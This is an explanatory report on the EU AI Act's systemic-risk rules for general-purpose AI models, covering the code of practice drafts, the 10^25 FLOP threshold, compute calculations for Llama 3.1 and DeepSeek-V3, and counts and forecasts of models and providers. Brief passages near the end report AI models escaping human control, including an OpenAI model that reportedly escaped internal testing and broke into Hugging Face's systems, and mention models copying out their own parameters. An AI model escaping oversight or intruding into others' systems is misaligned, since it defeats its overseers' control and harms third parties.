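# Will the providers of systemic-risk AI models stay few? Training costs, agent software and the EU threshold

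## The assumption that providers will be few

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers "general-purpose AI models", the kind that run inside chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Providers of the most capable models, which the law calls models "with systemic risk", must also test their models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act leaves much of the practical detail open, so the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the writing of a code of practice, which providers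 can choose to follow to show that they comply.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the experts wrote and published on 14 November, assumed that there would be "a small number" of both systemic-risk models and providers. The chairs and vice-chairs of the three working groups responsible for the systemic-risk rules stated this assumption in a signed explanatory box at the start of those rules. They said that if the numbers grew, they might have to change later drafts significantly, for instance by introducing more detailed tiers of measures that concentrate on the models with the largest risks.

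The assumption mattered because the measures were demanding. A provider would have to adopt a written framework for managing risk, run "best-in-class" evaluations, and repeat the relevant ones at least every six months while the model was in use. A few very large companies can do this work, and a regulator with limited staff can read what they submit. It is much less clear that two hundred companies could do it, or that the regulator could read all their submissions.

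### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks and developers can build it into many different products. A system is the working product, which combines one or more models with an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The Act's rules for systems depend on what people use the system for, while its rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the use.

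A provider is the company or person that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for payment. It can be based anywhere. The law firm CMS points out in *General-purpose AI models* that the provider of a system need not be the provider of the model inside it. If a small firm sells a contract-drafting tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude, the firm is the provider of the tool and Anthropic is the provider of the model. A lawyer who uses the tool is a user, with none of a model provider's duties.

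During training, computers process an enormous amount of data and adjust the model's parameters to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody sends it a request. The Act's main test for systemic risk counts only the computation used for training, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A company can therefore use a lot of computation for inference, for example by letting a model work longer on each problem, without bringing the model closer to the threshold.

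An agent is a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. Its software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it. People can write this software, often called scaffolding, without having trained the model. The AI Office accepted in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

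### What became of the caveat

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, moved the assumption to the drafting plan at the front. The chairs kept their warning that they might need to change the code significantly should "that assumption prove wrong", and again gave tiers as an example. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, by training it further on its own data, may become the provider of a new model. The chairs added that even if such modifications brought more providers into scope, each company's duties should cover only what it had changed.

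The chairs sounded more certain in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 11 March. They repeated the assumption and added that it "seems to be confirmed" by information from the AI Office that accompanied the draft. They removed the warning about tiers but kept the sentence about modifiers.

The chairs did not specify this information. They probably meant the AI Office's questions and answers, which the Office had updated to go with the draft, according to the European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). In the new version of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Office wrote that a handful of companies currently develop systemic-risk models, "although this may change in the future". It had written nearly the same thing in 2024. If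 this was the information they meant, it cannot confirm the assumption that providers will be few, because the Office was describing current providers and did not present its remark as a forecast.

The Office changed its position on people who modify models. In 2024 it wrote that their systemic-risk duties "may be limited", but in March 2025 it wrote that those duties "should only apply in clearly specified cases". Restricting the duties to specified cases is a way to keep the number of providers small by legal definition, however many people modify models.

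The safety and security chapter of the final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, contains neither the assumption nor the warning. The chairs put the assumption in a separate statement, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute prints above the chapter in its web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025). They wrote that they had drafted the chapter "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the compute threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. To keep the numbers from growing, they urged the Commission to update the threshold or narrow the category by other means. Eight months earlier, in November 2024, they had expected to rework the code if the numbers grew.

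The final text includes some relief for less dangerous models in another form. If a model is no more capable than an accepted reference model and poses no materially greater risk, its provider can skip external evaluation and need not publish a summary report. Small companies may also report in less detail. These concessions provide some of the relief that tiers would have provided, but only to providers who are already subject to the regime and have done enough assessment to show that they qualify.

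The European Commission has since treated the small number as a fact. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), its page for the finished code, describes the safety chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". In a later Q&A, last updated on 20 July 2026, the Commission refers to "a limited number of providers" and sets out no plan for a larger number, beyond a general promise to review the code at least every two years.

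### Bryson's objection and Brundage's question

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics and governance, called the assumption that providers will be few "a bad assumption" in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, written while the Code's third draft was open for comment in March 2025. She had believed that the future of AI would be low-energy and decentralised long before the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention with its cheaply trained models. She thinks the push for ever more data in pursuit of general intelligence makes no sense given basic statistics, and that even in surveillance and security, more data eventually becomes redundant. She suspects that the enormous scale of a few companies rests on a bubble that will soon collapse. The assumption also sounds to her like an attempt to shut out competitors.

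Not all of these reasons suggest that there will be more providers. Cheap, decentralised training would increase their number, but Bryson gives no figures for how cheap it might become. Diminishing returns to data would weaken the case for the largest training runs, yet a company may still pay a great deal for a small lead. If a bubble burst, it could easily leave fewer providers. The drafters' assumption could also be correct even if it suits the big companies.

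Bryson also argues, without relying on a forecast, that duties should follow the scale of the harm and not the size of the provider. She thinks the systemic-risk sections either apply to no one, which would make them useless, or are likely to apply to many more people than the chairs state, and she advises the chairs to plan for the latter. In her view, everyone has a slight chance of creating systemic risk (her example is Facebook in 2014), so every organisation that produces AI products should monitor for it and accept monitoring by others. The Act defines systemic risk much more narrowly, as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and no social network of 2014 would have qualified. Many organisations could therefore be able to do systemic damage, as Bryson argues, even if the chairs are right that few will have the legal duties.

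She bases her case on cheaper models and a broader view of risk. She does not mention fine-tuning, agent software or personal assistants, so her comments are not evidence for or against the idea that small companies could reach the same capabilities by building on other companies' models.

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, was more willing to accept the premise, at least for now. He had already commented on the first draft with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, in *On the EU AI Code of Practice* (Brundage and Ball, 2024). They did not discuss the box about small numbers, but they asked for a much narrower definition of systemic risk. They wanted to include only risks that a developer can measure before release, and to judge each model by how much risk it adds to what available models already pose. A company that only caught up with its competitors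 would add little risk by that measure, so the regulated group could stay small even as more companies reached the same level.

Early in 2025, Brundage wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that only a small number of companies can afford to make systemic-risk models "as currently defined", so a somewhat heavier burden on them is reasonable. He estimated that a company already taking sensible precautions would need at most one extra programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer. His main exception was a proposed target for the riskiest tests, under which a company would have spent 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's full abilities as on its largest non-safety project.

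Brundage gives no cost for a training run. The AI Office's figure for a model at the threshold was tens of millions of euros, which many large companies could afford. His claim about affordability is therefore more convincing for frontier models than for every model above the threshold. He seems aware of this, since he repeatedly says that whether the code makes sense depends largely on the threshold, and he wanted officials to review the two together every quarter.

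Brundage ends with a harder problem, which is that more and more models may in fact pose systemic risks. If the EU keeps raising the threshold, it will keep its attention on the riskiest systems, but he asks, "Do we focus only on models that pose systemic-er risks?" He answers that society has to become resilient to the misuse of models it once considered systemically risky, so that regulators can worry less about absolute levels of capability and more about relative ones. He hopes that investment in defences will achieve this, but calls it an unproven hypothesis.

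### Three different counts

Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things: systemic-risk models, their legal providers, or all the actors able to cause harm on that scale.

The number of systemic-risk models depends on the legal threshold and on what counts as one model. A company may release several a year, so the chairs could expect 5 to 15 providers and still worry about hundreds of models. The AI Office does not count different stages of a model's development as separate models, and in the final code one "model" can include many versions, some fine-tuned for particular purposes and some with access to different tools.

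The number of legal providers depends partly on money and partly on the rules about who is responsible for a model. Under guidelines that the Commission issued on 18 July 2025, as CMS summarises them, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Thousands of companies could therefore fine-tune powerful models without any of them becoming a provider. A developer can also avoid becoming one by never placing its model on the EU market. Brundage regards this as a big loophole, because a model that is stolen, put to military use or sold only outside the EU can still do damage in Europe. He suspects that such models will account for a growing share of the risk.

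Actors able to cause harm on that scale are the hardest to count. They might include a state, a criminal group that gets around a chatbot's safeguards, a company whose agent goes wrong in millions of homes, or someone who strips the protections from an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public). How many there are depends on what the models can do, who can access them and how good the defences are. In the European Commission's first draft, the chairs listed access to tools, the number of users, and the number, capacity and willingness of bad actors among the sources of systemic risk, and similar items remain in an appendix to the final chapter. These are factors for a model's provider to assess, and the code gives the actors themselves no duties unless they are also providers.

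The three numbers can move independently. If one company releases a very capable open-weight model, the legal count of models rises by one and the count of providers by at most one, while the number of people able to misuse the model may rise by thousands. If twenty companies train models past 10^25 FLOP after the frontier has moved far beyond that level, both legal counts rise but the danger may hardly change. If the Commission raises the threshold, as the chairs asked, the number of systemic-risk models will fall immediately, and perhaps the number of providers too, although the same people will still have the same models.

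## How a model comes to be classed as a systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act defines which models count as systemic risks, and Article 52 sets out the procedure for providers and the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 51*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, when a package of amendments took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises the package, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but changed neither article.

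A model is classed as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also class a model this way if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that level.

A model must be general-purpose before it can be classed as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech, for example, is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times that much computation. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind providers and only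 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority.

### The capability test and the compute threshold

Article 51 calls for evaluating capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but does not name any. The Commission is supposed to specify them in delegated acts, which are supplementary rules it can adopt without a new law. It had not done so when it issued the guidelines in July 2025.

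Classification depends mostly on training compute. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its provider used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it. The guidelines' sample calculation for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in a little over three weeks.

Read literally, the Act also covers a model that matches the most advanced models with less computation, and its provider would have to report it. However, the European Commission says in its answers to frequently asked questions that it does not expect providers to notify it of models below 10^25 FLOP, or to meet the safety duties for them, unless the Commission has designated them as posing a systemic risk.

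### Notification and rebuttal

The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies have to reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing they will use before they start pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities. A provider may therefore have to report a model months before it exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must track the computing it actually uses, because later training could push the model over. In the notification, the provider gives the amount to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at it. The Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%.

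The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, along with details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The European Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

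Safeguards are not grounds for exemption. A provider may have excellent filters against requests for help with weapons, but in the Commission's view the underlying model still poses the risk, and the filters are part of how the provider manages it.

The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

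The Commission's standard for "most advanced" rises as the frontier advances, so a provider whose model is only just above 10^25 FLOP will find it easier over time to argue that the model no longer belongs in the category. Rebuttals could therefore keep the number of systemic-risk models down even if hundreds cross the threshold. But every provider would have to prepare a case and the Commission would have to examine each one, so rebuttals would do little to reduce the workload of a regulator that is short of staff.

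### What counts as training computation

Under the guidelines' basic rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes post-training, the training after the pre-training run that teaches a model, for example, to follow instructions or reason through a problem. A developer that builds a model by merging the parameters of existing models must also count the computation that went into those models.

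Generating synthetic data, meaning training material produced by an AI model, can take a lot of computation, so the guidelines have a separate rule for it. If the data are not public, the provider must count the computation used to generate them, including any data it discards. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. The same reasoning seems to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well.

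Providers can leave out the following:

- synthetic data that anyone can already obtain
- safety tests and other evaluations
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where only the researchers learned something
- separate models that help with training, such as those that score answers
- the training of a "parent" model used in distillation

The exclusion for distillation has the largest effect on the number of providers. A company that trains a small model on a large model's outputs counts the computation used to generate those outputs, if they are private, but not the far larger amount used to train the large model. The small model can gain some of the large one's abilities while staying well below the threshold.

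The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so computation for later versions adds to the same total. A release with a new name may therefore legally be the same model as an earlier one. The Commission says it chose this reading "for now" to give providers legal certainty, and acknowledges that it may take non-public technical details to tell whether a release is a new model. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. New versions of them can benefit from the same delay because they count as the same model, so a version released today may not have to comply yet.

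These rules apply to a provider's own later training. Another company that trains the model further normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

### Two models on either side of the line

A provider can estimate its total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. It can also work from the design of the model. For many language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

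C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

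6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs more care. The formula in the guidelines is for "dense" models such as Llama 3.1, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts". It has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Since the aim is to count operations that the computers actually perform, the smaller number is the right one. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

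6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

Both estimates cover only pre-training, but an error of 30% would not move either model across the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For DeepSeek-V3 to reach it, post-training and private synthetic data would together have to take about twice as much computation as pre-training did.

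Meta used more than eleven times as much computation to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for its model, yet DeepSeek reported that its model matched or beat Llama on most of the benchmarks it ran. Because the law uses a fixed computation threshold, it presumes that Llama is a systemic risk but leaves out DeepSeek's roughly comparable model unless the Commission designates it. The threshold doesn't adjust for DeepSeek's five extra months or its more efficient design.

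A single comparison cannot show how often the threshold misclassifies models, and benchmark scores do not measure danger directly. Training computation is still useful to a regulator because, with similar methods, more of it generally produces a more capable model, and a company can estimate it before there is a model to test. The European Commission makes a similar case for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. It calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but keeps it because providers can work it out fairly easily.

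The two models also show how a fixed threshold becomes outdated. By late 2026 neither is close to the most advanced, so Meta would have a strong case for rebutting the presumption. The threshold alone would still put Llama 3.1 405B in the same category as the newest frontier models.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model with any amount of training computation, including one like DeepSeek-V3. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who help with enforcement. Annex XIII of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

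- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training computation, or related measures such as the estimated cost, time or energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use
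- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end-users

The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory statements before the Act's articles, calls for an overall assessment of such criteria. The annex sets no weights or passing score. Having 10,000 business users establishes only a model's reach, and the Commission would still have to decide whether its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

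The criteria on autonomy and tools matter most for agents. The European Commission says in its FAQ that either factor "can be decisive". A developer with a modest training budget could therefore come under the full regime if its model worked unusually well as an agent. The duties would fall on the model's provider, not on a start-up that writes agent software around somebody else's model.

A designated provider must comply as soon as the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons, and if the Commission refuses, it must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold whose provider failed to report it. In that case the duties date back to when the model first qualified, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

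The Commission has been slow to develop this route. In October 2025, its research centre published six reports on how to regulate general-purpose models, including work on reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Four months later, the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). It appointed the members of the scientific panel only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), ten months after the duties for providers began to apply. The Commission can designate models without the further rules or the panel, but a provider below the threshold has little guidance on how likely designation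 is.

### The duties that follow

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four extra duties: testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security (the text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). Providers must test with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model behave dangerously. They must consider risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use. They must report incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The security duty also covers the physical infrastructure the model runs on.

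In the European Commission's interpretation, risk assessment continues for as long as the model exists, and serious incidents include theft of the model's parameters and cases in which the model itself copies them out. Developers who release an open-weight model free of charge under a genuinely open licence can normally skip much of the technical documentation, but not if the model poses a systemic risk.

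Providers can rely on the code of practice at least until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical norm for meeting the duties. A provider that follows neither must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Act applies the same four duties to models that only just cross the threshold, although the code allows some relief in how providers carry them out.

### No public list of models

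Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced any designation. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports that in September the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

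The AI Office is nevertheless supervising providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped human control. But outsiders cannot tell how many providers have notified it, for which models, or whether any have won an exemption.

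Even a complete list would depend largely on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter about this problem from The Future Society, two other nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including how much computation they have used. Otherwise, a company that underestimated its total, or counted too little of its synthetic data, could leave a model off the list without the Commission noticing.

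## How many models and providers there are, and the forecasts

There is no official list, so outsiders have to count from public information. The most thorough count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much computation went into each model in its database. It has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. As of November 2026, the newest models on its list dated from mid-2025, so 33 is too low for today.

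Many more models exceed the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model. In July 2025 The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch had counted at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

### How Epoch counted

Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. To find models from less familiar developers, it searched benchmark results and leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models. It looked for scores as good as those of the weakest models known to be above the threshold.

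Epoch calculated training computation directly when developers had published enough information. Otherwise, it often estimated the amount from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models with known totals. When Epoch tested this method by hiding the known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, an error large enough to move the model across the legal threshold.

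Only nine of the 33 entries have Epoch's "high-precision" label. None of the nine is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although these three companies made 19 of the 33. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate, and Epoch included them because they perform well and their developers have plenty of computing power. In its wider database, Epoch warns that a "speculative" estimate can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot rule out, so the true count for mid-2025 could have been as high as 55.

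Epoch and the Commission also differ over what counts as one model. Epoch leaves out fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 405B, but it lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, though it thinks o1 and o3 build on an earlier frontier model. If two or more of these three came from the same large pre-training run, the Commission would count those as one model.

In spring 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a much lower count, 12, to Epoch. That cannot be the total, because Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had already counted more than 30 in June 2025. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so the site may have mistaken the number of developers for the number of models.

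Epoch saw about two new models a month cross the threshold in 2024. At that pace, the total would have reached nearly 70 by early December 2026. That figure is an extrapolation, but there is little doubt that the total is rising. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

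### Undisclosed and unreleased models

Epoch AI's list has only two models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. A later Epoch summary adds Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, which was still the largest known training run as of September 2026.

A count of three is almost certainly too low. Epoch finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so on that trend somebody would have completed a training run six or seven times larger than Grok 4's by September 2026. Growth may have slowed, but more likely companies have stopped publishing how much computation they use. Stanford's AI Index (2026) found that frontier developers were disclosing less.

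Missing computation figures can make the count too low or too high. The count may omit a strong model because nobody can estimate its computation. For example, a table by Epoch AI has no computation figure for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. Estimates based on benchmark scores can be too high for newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores for this reason.

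Public counts also miss unreleased models. Many of these are outside the legal count too, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, calls this a structural gap in the law. Its main example is an OpenAI model that escaped from internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not put that model on the market, so it is unclear whether the duties for systemic-risk models applied to it.

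Hidden models affect the count of providers less than the count of models. If OpenAI has trained three large models in secret, it is still one provider. The count of providers is wrong only if outsiders miss all of a developer's models above the threshold, which is most likely for a company that is new to training at this scale or sells mainly in its home market.

### From 33 models to a dozen developers

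Grouping Epoch's list by developer gives the following, with signatures as of September 2026:

| Developer | Home country | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | Signed the code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | Yes |
| Google | United States | 6 | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 2 | No |
| xAI | United States | 2 | Safety chapter only |
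| Inflection AI | United States | 2 | No |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 | No |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | No |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | No |
| Huawei | China | 1 | No |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | No |

Seven American companies made 26 of the 33 models, and Mistral is the only developer from the EU.

Some of the twelve may not be providers under the Act, because they may have no model on the EU market. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI clearly have one. Nvidia and Zhipu publish open-weight models that people in the EU can download. ByteDance and Huawei built the models on the list mainly for Chinese customers, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, built its model for its own business. Inflection has largely stopped competing to build such models. That leaves about eight companies, within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the code's chairs expected.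 The number would still be in that range if a few other large companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Alibaba, had crossed the threshold since mid-2025.

The group has only recently become stable. At the end of 2023 only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had a model on this scale. Anthropic, Mistral, Zhipu, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, ByteDance and Aramco joined them in 2024, and Huawei followed in 2025 with Pangu Ultra. In about eighteen months the number of developers quadrupled and the number of models rose from 4 to 33. The clearest departure is Inflection, a chatbot start-up that lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. The five leading developers whose computing power Epoch tracks in 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, its current name for xAI) were all in the group by the end of 2024.

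### Signatures and other official traces

The code's signatories are a poor guide to the number of systemic-risk providers. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The list does not show which chapters the others signed. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that neither have nor plan to have a systemic-risk model may sign the safety chapter. Many signatories are small or specialised, such as the French start-up Pleias and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb.

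Only five of the twelve developers in the table have signed the safety chapter or the whole code. Meta refused to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The list of signatories also changes for reasons that have little to do with frontier AI. Accexible was the first name on a version that the European Commission published in spring 2026, but it was no longer listed by September.

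The AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in August 2026, according to Huxiu. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also reports that dozens of companies received them. Huxiu says the first requests concerned systemic risk, but the Commission did not publish the full list of recipients. The Commission can question any provider of a general-purpose model, so some of these companies may not have systemic-risk models. Even so, the AI Office has already contacted at least twice as many companies as the chairs expected to have the heaviest duties.

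The number of new models can also be estimated from the training-data summaries that providers must publish for general-purpose models, though providers have until 2027 to do so for models released before August 2025. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reported finding 39 summaries and thought that another 20 models should have had one. If they missed few models, companies placed roughly 60 new general-purpose models on the EU market in the requirement's first year, and only some of those would have been above 10^25 FLOP.

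### The April 2025 forecast

In April 2025, forecasters used Epoch's records of "notable" models to estimate how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Notable models include those that were state of the art, highly cited or widely used. The forecasters' historical data covered 2017 to 2023.

They projected how much computation would go into training and how it would be spread across new models, then counted the models above each threshold. One input was growth in training computation of about 4.1 times a year. The spread matters because in a typical year a few models use nearly as much computation as the largest training run, while many more use a small fraction of that amount. As computation rises across the whole distribution, a fixed threshold that once covered only the few largest models begins to cover the many smaller ones as well.

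They expected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Their median for 10^26 FLOP was 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. These are running totals, and each year adds more models than the one before. Even the low end of the first interval is three times Epoch's count for mid-2025. About half of the models above 10^25 FLOP would also be above 10^26, so raising the threshold tenfold would leave the Commission with about 80 models by the end of 2028.

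The forecast's assumed growth in training computation, 4.1 times a year, now looks high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Over three and a half years, computation would increase about 140-fold at the assumed rate, but only about 25-fold at 2.5 times a year. Training could grow faster than chip sales for a while if companies gave it a larger share of their chips, but they also need those chips to serve customers. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP might still reach the forecast range, since a developer with a frontier-sized budget can afford several training runs at that level. The forecast for 10^26 FLOP depends more heavily on rapid growth.

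A month later Epoch AI published its own forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It estimates the size of each year's largest training run from investment in hardware, the computation each dollar buys and the length of the run. It combines this estimate with the total number of notable models, the number near the frontier and the historical spread of computation. In the median scenario, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year and uses a $200 billion cluster of chips by 2030, while the total number of notable models grows by 18% a year.

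In that scenario, about 30 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch's conservative scenario, in which investment stalls and only one or two developers keep spending at the highest level, gives 61 models by 2030. Its aggressive scenario gives 528, with a trillion-dollar cluster and more than 50 models near the frontier. If the number of models grew at a constant rate between Epoch's median figures of 30 and 235, it would reach about 120 by the end of 2028, which is above the April median of 81 but within its interval.

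Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Epoch had computation figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023. It estimates that including the other 26 would change its projections much less than the choice of scenario does. It also warns that its projections become too low as a threshold falls far behind the frontier, because Epoch is less likely to record ordinary models.

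### A threshold that moves with the frontier

The April forecasters also considered a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest run to date. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number hardly grows because every record-breaking run raises the threshold for later models.

Epoch's list allows a rough check for the first half of 2025. Grok-3, which xAI released in February, set the record at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the relative threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Four released models exceed it on Epoch's estimates: Grok-3, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 only just exceeds it, on a speculative estimate. Epoch gives no numerical estimate for five more models from that half-year: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's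 video generator Veo 3.

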